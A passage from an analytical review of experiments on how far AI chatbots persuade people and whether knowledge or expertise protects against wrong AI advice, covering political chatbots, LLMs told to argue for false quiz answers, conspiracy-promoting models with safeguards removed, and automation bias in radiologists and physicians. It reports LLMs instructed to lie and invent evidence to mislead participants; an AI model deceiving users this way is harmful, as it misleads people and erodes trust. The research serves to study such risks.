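The errors don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one LLM that it could make up evidence, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they simply told it to use information. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. So a listener who caught every error in one of the most persuasive conversations would still have heard about 16 accurate claims for the same side. Catching errors might lead that listener to distrust the other claims, but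 the experiments did not test this.

#### The missing analysis

Hackenburg and colleagues had the data for a strong test of whether political knowledge affects how much AI persuades people. They recorded participants' political knowledge and gave the scores to some of the LLMs, along with details such as age, education and party, so that the LLMs could tailor their arguments. The contents list of their supplement includes analyses by model, strategy, tailoring and accuracy, but none by political knowledge.

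The two studies that used these details for tailoring together had 47,417 participants. By the formula from the first section, a study of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 1.3 points between better and worse informed people, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and equal groups. Unequal groups would make the test less sensitive, but it would still be far more precise than the other experiments discussed here.

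Tailoring added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages. The small gain is evidence that people differ little in which arguments work best on them, but they could still differ in how far the same argument moves them. Suppose argument A would move uninformed people 12 points and informed people 6, while argument B would move them 8 and 4. Argument A works better for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing, even though uninformed people move twice as far.

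#### Expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that LLMs might surpass elite human persuaders because LLMs can produce so much information so quickly, but their experiments did not include human persuaders. Even if the researchers are right, an LLM that beats a debate champion at persuading the public may still fail to persuade experts on the subject.

### Familiar and unfamiliar issues

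Lin and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots have more influence on less familiar subjects. By the autumn of 2024, Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, while many Massachusetts voters had probably thought little about legalizing psychedelics. This may mean that people are easier to persuade when they know less about a subject.

The contrast arises partly because the 22.7-point difference for the psychedelics measure excludes people with extreme views, while the 2.9-point difference for the presidential race includes them. This can't be the whole explanation. Chatbots that argued against people with strong views on psychedelics moved them 8.5 points on average, weighting the two groups by size. The presidential chatbots can't have moved opposing voters by more than about 3 points on average, unless they also pushed away supporters of the candidate they argued for.

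American preferences were also more settled. Ratings before the conversation, together with the experimental conditions, accounted for 94% of the variation in ratings afterwards in the US and 80% in Canada. People may have settled preferences because they know a lot, are loyal to a party, or have had months to hear both campaigns.

Chatbots could have more influence on unfamiliar issues even if less informed people are no easier to persuade than others on any given issue. The next table uses invented effects. In both versions, 10% of people know little about the presidential race and 90% know little about the ballot measure.

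| Invented explanation | Presidential race: know little / know a lot | Ballot measure: know little / know a lot | Average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge makes the difference | 12 / 2 | 12 / 2 | 3 and 11 |
| Something else about the issue makes the difference | 3 / 3 | 11 / 11 | 3 and 11 |

The averages are identical, so they can't distinguish the explanations. Researchers would have to compare people who know different amounts about the same issue.

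Several other features of an issue could produce the second pattern, most obviously party cues. Voters know which party a presidential candidate represents, and in Zaller's model they use this to reject arguments from the other side. A ballot measure on psychedelics offers fewer such cues. Voters in a presidential race have also heard many competing arguments, so one more would have less effect. Supporting a candidate can also become part of how people see themselves, which is less likely with a proposal they have just read about.

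Weak party cues are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The main candidates in Canada and Poland also had the backing of well-known parties, yet the difference between opposing chatbots was more than three times as large there as in the US. Unfamiliar candidates might explain some of the pattern, since Mark Carney had become Canada's prime minister only weeks before the election. But the experiments also differed in timing, participants and LLMs.

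Research on human campaigns offers a closer comparison. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied the 2020 US presidential election in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2023). According to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of the results, information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less about, and messages with more information were more persuasive.

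Both main candidates in that election had clear party labels, so a lack of party cues can't easily explain why information about one would persuade more than information about the other. The finding fits the Bayesian model, in which new evidence changes uncertain beliefs more, and it makes knowledge a more plausible explanation for the larger effects on unfamiliar issues. But it compares what voters know about different candidates, so it doesn't establish that poorly informed voters are persuaded more than well-informed ones when both hear about the same candidate. Candidates also differ in how strongly people feel about them, and one of the two in 2020 was the sitting president.

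Researchers could separate the explanations by extending the teaching experiment proposed earlier. They would use one unfamiliar proposal and also tell a random half of participants which party supports it. If knowledge is the cause, the lesson should shrink the persuasion effect even among people who aren't told the party's position. If party cues are the cause, naming the party should shrink the effect among people who would normally oppose that party, whether or not they had the lesson.

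### From experiments to everyday use

People in these experiments might not talk to a political chatbot outside a study. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real political settings. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI. They cite preliminary work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues suggesting that the conditions in which chatbots are most persuasive may be the hardest to create outside a survey.

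In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, paid participants let the three minutes run out without sending a message in 391 conversations, fewer than one in ten. Excluding these conversations raised the odds ratio comparing steered with unsteered models from 3.36 to 3.66. If uninterested people were the most likely to stay silent, their silence would have made them look harder to persuade than they are when they engage.

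A chatbot could try to get around this reluctance by slipping its arguments into ordinary conversations. But if it had to wait for users to raise a subject such as economic policy, it would have few chances to persuade people who seldom discuss economics. The receive-accept-sample model predicts that inattention protects the least informed in this way.

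## Experiments with AI that argues for false answers

Most experiments with political chatbots did not analyse what participants knew, and political opinions have no agreed right answer. If a voter moves 5 points towards a chatbot's view on immigration, researchers can't tell from that shift alone whether the voter was misled. With questions that have known answers, they can record who is right beforehand, have a chatbot argue for the wrong answer, and count how many people give up the right one. They can also have the chatbot argue for the right answer with people who are wrong, and measure the truth advantage directly by comparing the two results.

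These questions also measure each person's knowledge of the topic, but only roughly, because someone who guesses between two options will be right half the time.

### Talking people out of right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that used this design. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, though many people say day 5. Another asks which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and average accuracy in the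 first experiment was 49%, about the same as random guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually an LLM that was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

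| Experiment | People advised | Question in the fifth conversation | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | One the person was unsure about | Yes | Helpful, mixed or unhelpful LLM |
| 2 | 128 | One the person was unsure about | No | Helpful, mixed or unhelpful LLM |
| 3 | 420 | The one the person was most confidently right about | A random half | Helpful or unhelpful LLM, in conversation or as a one-line hint |
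| 4 | 263 | One the person was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | Helpful or mixed, either an LLM or another participant |

To find out whether arguing for the truth helps, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the advisor's answer was unrelated to its record so far. These were the first conversations in all four experiments and the fifth conversations in experiments 1, 2 and 4. They included 677 in which an LLM disagreed with a participant. The LLM won the participant over 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The gap depended heavily on how confident people had been, as the model's predictions show:

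| Participant's first answer | LLM argues for | Persuaded, if 50% confident | Persuaded, if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right | A falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Truth advantage | | 1 point | 17 points |

Unsure people were about as easy to talk out of a right answer as a wrong one. The truth advantage appears at high confidence because confidence helped people who were right keep their answers but made little difference to people who were wrong. The drop from 83% to 77% could easily be due to chance.

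A likely reason is that people who are both right and confident more often have an explanation that holds up when challenged. Someone who has worked out that the jar must be half full one day before it is full can point this out, while someone who is sure of day 5 has little to say in its defense once the chatbot explains the doubling. When the LLM had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. But concessions don't explain the pooled result, because they were rare in those 677 conversations, and the link between confidence and the truth advantage became stronger when the researchers excluded conversations with concessions.

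#### Why 60% is still high

The 60% figure means an LLM arguing for a false answer would persuade six in ten people who were right and 90% sure. Few of them would have changed their answers on their own. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a spontaneous switch as half the gap between a person's confidence and 100%, which is 25% for someone who is 50% confident and 5% for someone who is 90% confident. On that estimate, the LLM raised the share who switched by 57 percentage points among people who were 50% confident (82 minus 25) and by 55 among those who were 90% confident (60 minus 5).

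By that calculation, much of the apparent protection comes from confident people's general reluctance to change an answer. Some protection remains, because the effect still falls from 76% to 58% when measured as a share of the people who would otherwise have kept their right answer. The formula is an assumption, because no group in these experiments reconsidered its answers without advice.

In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, the chatbot argued against the answer that each participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. It persuaded 42% of them, and confidence moved an average of 39 points towards the false answer on a scale where 100 points is a complete reversal. Part of this movement is regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked each person's most extreme rating. Confidence also fell by 8 points in earlier conversations where the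 advisor agreed with the participant's answer. Most of the 39 points remain after subtracting a fall of that size, so these participants did not generally resist the chatbot's arguments. A backfire effect would have been hard to detect, because someone who is already 95% sure can become only slightly surer.

These experiments did not randomly assign confidence. Most of the low-confidence answers in the pooled data came from the fifth conversations of experiments 1 and 2, while most of the high-confidence ones came from other conversations about other questions, so differences between the questions could explain some of the result. But the pattern was similar in the first conversations alone, where 82% were persuaded of truths and 60% of falsehoods, and this gap grew with confidence.

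#### Human advisors

In experiment 4, some participants received advice from another participant instead of an LLM. In the fifth conversation, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The LLM, now GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. People who had the right answer were therefore about twice as likely to abandon it after talking to the LLM as after talking to a person.

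The truth advantage looks larger for human advisors than for LLMs, at 32 points against 15, but the difference is not statistically significant. The human figure may partly reflect how badly people lie. Human advisors did worst when defending a false answer they had earlier rejected, succeeding 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen the false answer. An LLM doesn't seem to have the same difficulty arguing for a falsehood, which removes a cue that may help people in ordinary arguments.

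### Feedback on accuracy

Participants could learn to distrust a bad advisor only if someone told them the right answers. The table shows how often the LLM won the final disagreement in the first three experiments, excluding mixed advisors and one-line hints.

| Participant's first answer | Feedback | After four helpful conversations | After four unhelpful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
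| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an LLM that had just argued for four wrong answers was as persuasive as one that had argued for four right ones (the gap between 38% and 48% is within the range of chance), even though participants held confident views on those first four questions, half of them correct. People without feedback often kept a right answer when the LLM argued against it, but they didn't conclude that the LLM was unreliable or discount what it said next.

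People resisted the LLM best when they had both confidence and feedback. Those who were confident in a correct answer and had seen the LLM fail four times gave up their answer only 21% of the time, the only rate in these conversations that was not clearly above chance. Unsure people with the same feedback rated the unhelpful LLM 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. They may have had no better source, since they did not trust their own first answer either.

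Feedback also made people more likely to abandon a correct answer when the LLM had a good record. Among people who were confidently right, 67% gave up their answer when they knew that the LLM had been right four times, compared with 38% of those who had the same helpful advisor but no feedback. Deferring to a source with a perfect record is reasonable, and the Bayesian model described earlier predicts it. But it means a chatbot that is usually right may be better able to mislead a well-informed person when it is wrong.

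Everyday users rarely get this kind of feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical dispute or a career move may not learn for years, if ever, whether the answer was right. People who know a subject well can get some feedback by checking the chatbot on points they are sure of. The results without feedback suggest that many people don't do this, at least over four short conversations.

### Careful thinking and self-rated expertise

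Jones and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics associated with resistance. In the first three experiments, participants completed a questionnaire about how easily they are persuaded, which included a measure of need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People one standard deviation higher on this measure were about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the LLM's answer. By comparison, the difference between unsure and confident people who were right was 22 points. The 4-point difference falls just short of significance after correction for the number of subscales tested, but the corresponding result for changes in confidence remains significant.

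People who rated their own expertise in physics or logic more highly were no harder to persuade on questions in that field, and the same was true when the researchers combined these two fields with probability. In probability alone, people who claimed more expertise were, if anything, easier to persuade, though a single result of that kind among several tests may well be chance. People with higher self-ratings in a field were also slightly more accurate and slightly more confident on its questions.

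These findings are some of the most direct evidence on whether topic knowledge protects people from a chatbot that argues for false answers, and they don't support the idea that it does. But they are a weak test of real expertise. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". If self-described experts hardly outperform others on the questions, there is little reason to expect them to defend their answers much better. Trained professionals working in their own field could respond differently.

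Another weakness is that participants answered the need for cognition questions and rated their expertise after the conversations. Students might have rated their own physics knowledge lower after a chatbot talked them out of several physics answers. That would tend to make people with low ratings look more persuadable, so it can't easily explain why expertise showed no benefit, but the same effect could have inflated the result for need for cognition.

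Another result suggests that engaging with the arguments matters. Some participants in experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the LLM's answer, with no conversation. During the first four rounds without feedback, 25% of those who disagreed with a true hint adopted it, compared with 32% of those who disagreed with a false one. In conversations, the figures were 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones. People who saw only the hint were less likely to be misled but also much less likely to be corrected, and they showed no sign of telling true hints from false ones. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which knowledge helps people distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, because only the conversations gave participants arguments to evaluate.

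### A quiz with money at stake

Students who earn nothing for a right answer may defer to a chatbot because they don't much care whether they are right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered bonuses to both quiz takers and human persuaders. In their main study, 888 Americans took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, and the most accurate earned a bonus worth twice the basic fee. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants, the most persuasive of whom could earn the same bonus. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

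| Condition | Accuracy | Change from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than paid human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for false ones. A follow-up with another LLM, DeepSeek v3, found a gain of 8.3 points from correct arguments and a loss of 17.5 points from false ones.

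These results show a truth advantage by one measure but not by another. Participants chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% when it was deceptive. But 70% of answers were right without a persuader, so much of the agreement with the truthful Claude would have occurred anyway. Deception changed accuracy slightly more than truth did.

These changes are most usefully compared with the number of answers that could have changed. About 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, and the truthful Claude corrected roughly 41% of them (12 percentage points). About 70% were right, and the deceptive Claude turned roughly 22% of them wrong (15 percentage points). For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%. These calculations treat the net change as if nobody moved away from the persuader's answer. By this measure, people who would have been right were harder to move than people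 who would have been wrong, as in the pooled analysis by Jones and colleagues.

The share of right answers lost was also far lower than the 60% to 82% that Jones and colleagues predicted for people who started out right. This may be partly because people knew more of the quiz answers. Many of the quiz questions were about familiar facts, such as the surname of the author of *1984*, whereas accuracy on the reasoning questions was no better than guessing. But the quiz also offered money, used different LLMs and included questions whose answers nobody yet knew, such as whether a share price would rise.

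Liu and colleagues could not test whether being right beforehand protected people, because quiz takers answered each question only once, after the conversation. The closest substitute is question difficulty. More than 90% of people who took the quiz alone were right on each of 12 easy questions. Excluding these questions raised the share of people who chose the deceptive Claude's answer from 46% to 50%, so people were misled less often on the easy questions. But it also reduced the accuracy loss Claude caused from 15.1 points to 10.9, so accuracy must have fallen more on the easy questions than on the rest.

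Both can be true because people start with more right answers on easy questions, so deception can turn more of them wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deception lowers accuracy from 95% to 70% on an easy question and from 60% to 45% on a hard one. People still do better on the easy question, but their accuracy falls by 25 points there and only 15 on the hard one. The actual comparison is harder to interpret because the remaining questions included most of the forecasts, but it still doesn't support the idea that deceptive AI does harm only on questions people know little about.

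Unlike Jones and colleagues' participants, the quiz takers grew warier without any feedback. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who went along with it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who went along with human persuaders did not fall. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, quiz takers went along with Claude 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. There was no similar drop after a human persuader had argued for the wrong answer, which makes it less likely that these people were simply stubborn.

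A person who is sure of one answer can catch the chatbot in an error without being told, and then trust it less on the next question, where they may know nothing. The two studies disagree on whether people do this, and differences in money, questions or the number of conversations could each explain why.

### Conspiracy theories and people who are unsure

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, introduced in the first section, used false claims that matter more in the real world than those about balloons and sourdough. Automated fact-checking rated as false 91% of the conspiracy theories participants chose. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change in the three studies that used GPT-4o.

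| Version of GPT-4o | Told to argue for the conspiracy | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the LLM could make things up, it was on average about equally effective at arguing for and against conspiracy theories. People rated the LLM that promoted conspiracies as giving them more new information than the one that argued against them. However, large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the LLM argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

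Requiring the LLM to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the helpful one largely intact. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the LLM failed to argue for the conspiracy and often ended up arguing against it. In a fourth study with newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracies even without an instruction to be accurate, and participants' belief fell by 14 points when researchers told the model to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

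The remaining rise of 4.6 points matters for whether knowledge protects people, because an LLM can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Knowing enough to spot an invented statistic doesn't protect a listener against this. The listener would need to know what the LLM had omitted, which usually takes much deeper knowledge of the subject.

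Corrections worked well. After the conversation, people whom the LLM had encouraged to believe a conspiracy learned that it might have lied to them, then talked to a second LLM that rebutted its false claims. With the safeguards removed, belief fell by 19 points after the correction, ending almost 6 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, few people who have been misled receive an immediate, personal correction from a source that admits the deception.

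These results are weak evidence about well-informed people, because Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure. Participants had to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, explain both their belief and their doubts, and rate it between 25 and 75. This let the researchers compare movement up and down from a similar starting point, but it excluded firm sceptics and firm believers. A structural engineer who has studied the collapse of the World Trade Center would probably rate the theory that 9/11 was an inside job close to 0, and so could not have discussed it in the study. In the Bayesian model, uncertain people should move most, so the effects are probably larger than the same chatbots would have on people who know the evidence and are sure of it.

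Being unsure is also different from being uninformed, and the studies did not test what people knew about their conspiracy theory. They did record education, which was at best a minor influence. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy was 1.6 points smaller among people with one standard deviation more education. By comparison, the estimated gap was 39.1 points for the quarter of people who were easiest to sway and 17.5 points for the quarter who were hardest. A smaller gap also means that beliefs moved less overall, so any resistance that educated people had to false claims may have come with some resistance to true ones.

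### Moral judgments without a right answer

Confidence also predicts who changes their mind when no answer is correct, though less consistently. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the switch version, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. After each judgment, participants read aloud an argument by ChatGPT for the opposite view and judged the dilemma again.

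About a third of participants reversed their judgment, 32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without reading an argument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. In both dilemmas, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Low confidence predicted reversal only in the switch dilemma.

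The age differences cast some doubt on the idea that confidence protects people. Older adults were more confident in their judgments than younger adults, yet 39% of them reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma, compared with 23% of younger adults. Across both dilemmas, the age difference in reversals was not quite significant, but older adults' ratings shifted significantly further in the switch dilemma. A confident 75-year-old may therefore be easier to persuade than a less confident 20-year-old, even if confidence predicts resistance among people of the same age. Older adults were also less likely to have used an LLM before (12%, compared with 84% of younger adults).

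Tamura and colleagues also gave participants a full intelligence test, which includes general knowledge questions. Older adults who reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma had scored lower on these questions, but they had also scored lower on eight of the other nine parts of the test, from vocabulary to visual puzzles. The reversals therefore can't be attributed to a lack of knowledge in particular. There was no such difference in the switch dilemma or among younger adults. The results also can't show that the people who changed their minds were misled, because the dilemmas have no right answer.

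### Confidence and knowledge

Confidence makes people harder to persuade whether their answer is right or wrong, so it is useful only when they are right. In the surveys by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were chosen to be misleading, so the figure would be lower for most everyday beliefs.

As a rough illustration of the predictions from their pooled analysis, suppose people give 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 55 are right and 45 wrong. An LLM that argues against the right answers would persuade 60% of the people who gave them, so 33 right answers would be lost. An LLM that argues against the wrong answers would persuade 77%, so about 35 errors would be corrected. In these experiments, most confident people who were wrong accepted correction, though some resisted, and confidence made them only slightly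 harder to correct, if at all.

The difference between 60% and 77% suggests that something besides confidence affected how far people moved. In the simple Bayesian model, people who are equally sure and find the message equally reliable should move equally far. Here, people who were right moved less than people who were wrong but just as sure. The people who were right may have known something that helped them recognize the flaws in the LLM's argument. Or a false answer may be harder to argue for, so anyone would find the case for it weaker.

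Researchers can't separate these explanations using only right answers and confidence ratings, because a lucky guesser can also feel sure. They could ask people to explain each answer before the conversation, then compare those who understand why the balloon moves forward with those who are equally confident but can't say why. If understanding protects people, the first group should keep the right answer more often when both groups face the same false argument.

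## Experiments with professionals who receive wrong AI advice

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students who rated themselves as experts hardly outperformed their classmates, so they were a weak test of whether topic knowledge protects people. Trained professionals are a much better test. Most of the evidence on them comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong AI advice about a case with a known diagnosis and count how often the doctors follow it.

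Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is known to be more reliable.

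Many of these studies compare doctors who received wrong advice with doctors who received right advice, which makes the harm look larger than it is. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly without AI, 85% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice. The two advice groups differ by 20 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 10.

### Experience in radiology

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

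Later experiments used other tasks and kinds of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in brain scans, with and without an AI tool that sometimes flagged healthy vessels. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a cancer risk estimate that was randomly right or wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category.

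| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and then wrong suggestions | 80% → 20% | 81% → 25% | 82% → 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next step for the patient, with right and then wrong estimates | 77% → 45% | No such group | 91% → 89% |
| Kim and colleagues | Falsely flagged vessels rated certainly healthy, without and then with AI | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
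| Pesapane's study, reported by AuntMinnieEurope | Altered ratings that radiologists followed | 42% | 37% | 30% |

The least experienced group was swayed most by the wrong advice in all four studies, which supports the common view's first claim. But the groups were small. Pesapane's study had only two radiologists at each level, and the gap between 42% and 30% is seven decisions out of 60. Other differences between junior and senior doctors could also contribute to the gap.

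The studies had conflicting results on whether experience can make people immune to wrong AI advice. Very experienced radiologists did far worse with wrong suggestions in the 2023 experiment, while trainees in their fourth or fifth year were almost unaffected in the 2026 one. A likely reason is that the trainees' task made the errors easier to spot. The wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the trainees worked from written descriptions, so they didn't have to interpret an image. Advanced trainees typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage trainees.

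One result from the trainees resembles a backfire effect. In cancer cases, advanced trainees chose the correct next step 88% of the time with correct estimates and 96% of the time when the estimates were wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues speculate that contradictory advice made the trainees more careful, but the difference was only two answers out of 25 and could easily be due to chance.

Inexperienced doctors also gained most when the AI was right. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers found 69% of real aneurysms without the tool and 100% with it, while the other readers already found about 95% without it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

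### Cancers that the AI missed

Long experience gave much less protection in a study of cancers that the AI missed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using the AI.

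False alarms did not mislead the same readers. For the 14 healthy cases the AI wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggest that people may dismiss false alarms more readily than they notice omissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Experts can check a spot the AI has flagged, but they have no such prompt when it misses something. However, readers may have become more reluctant to call patients back in the second round, which would explain both changes.

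### Language models that offer evidence

Unlike a mark on a scan, an LLM's diagnosis can come with an explanation for a doctor to assess. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

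Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the errors lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Training did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but we can't tell from this trial whether it helped, because everyone had received it.

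A study of skin specialists comes closer to testing persuasion by argument. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an LLM's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The design also allows a truth advantage to be calculated, as in the quiz experiments with students.

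| Physician's judgment of the citations | Wrong at first, adopted the LLM's right answer | Right at first, gave up the right answer when the LLM was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the LLM's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) | 12 points |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) | 26 points |
| All cases | 64% (110 of 171) | 35% (17 of 48) | 29 points |

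Physicians resisted wrong answers very well when the citations looked irrelevant, but poorly when they looked convincing. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which knowledgeable people respond to the apparent quality of the evidence. But a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without showing that the answer is correct. The overall truth advantage is larger than in either row above it because right answers had convincing citations more often (71% of the time, compared with 48% for wrong answers).

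These results come from only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and the LLM was wrong. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly vary the citations. Physicians judged the citations after seeing the LLM's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged them more favorably. The physicians gave up right answers much less often than the students did (35% compared with 71%), but they answered different questions and their LLM could not argue back.

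Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed 36% of the AI's wrong suggestions, but only 18% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heatmap round came last, so practice may have contributed to the drop. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it is still an open question whether the fluent language of LLMs makes automation bias worse than it is with simpler tools.

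### Cadets and the public

Few studies in law, finance, forecasting or other fields outside medicine compare experts and novices who receive the same misleading AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that controlled experiments often use artificial tasks that don't engage real expertise.

The military experiment by Kahn and colleagues is a partial exception. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In easier trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and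 performance in practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. This comparison is hard to interpret. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the figures probably include people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

Several things could explain why cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. They averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52%, about the same as guessing. They had also received military and AI training, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Cadets are trainees rather than experts in identifying aircraft, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of topic knowledge.

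Cadets paid more attention than the public to how reliable their source was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Each group changed its answers about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst, so the tendency to follow advice was not specific to AI.

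### When experts ignore good advice

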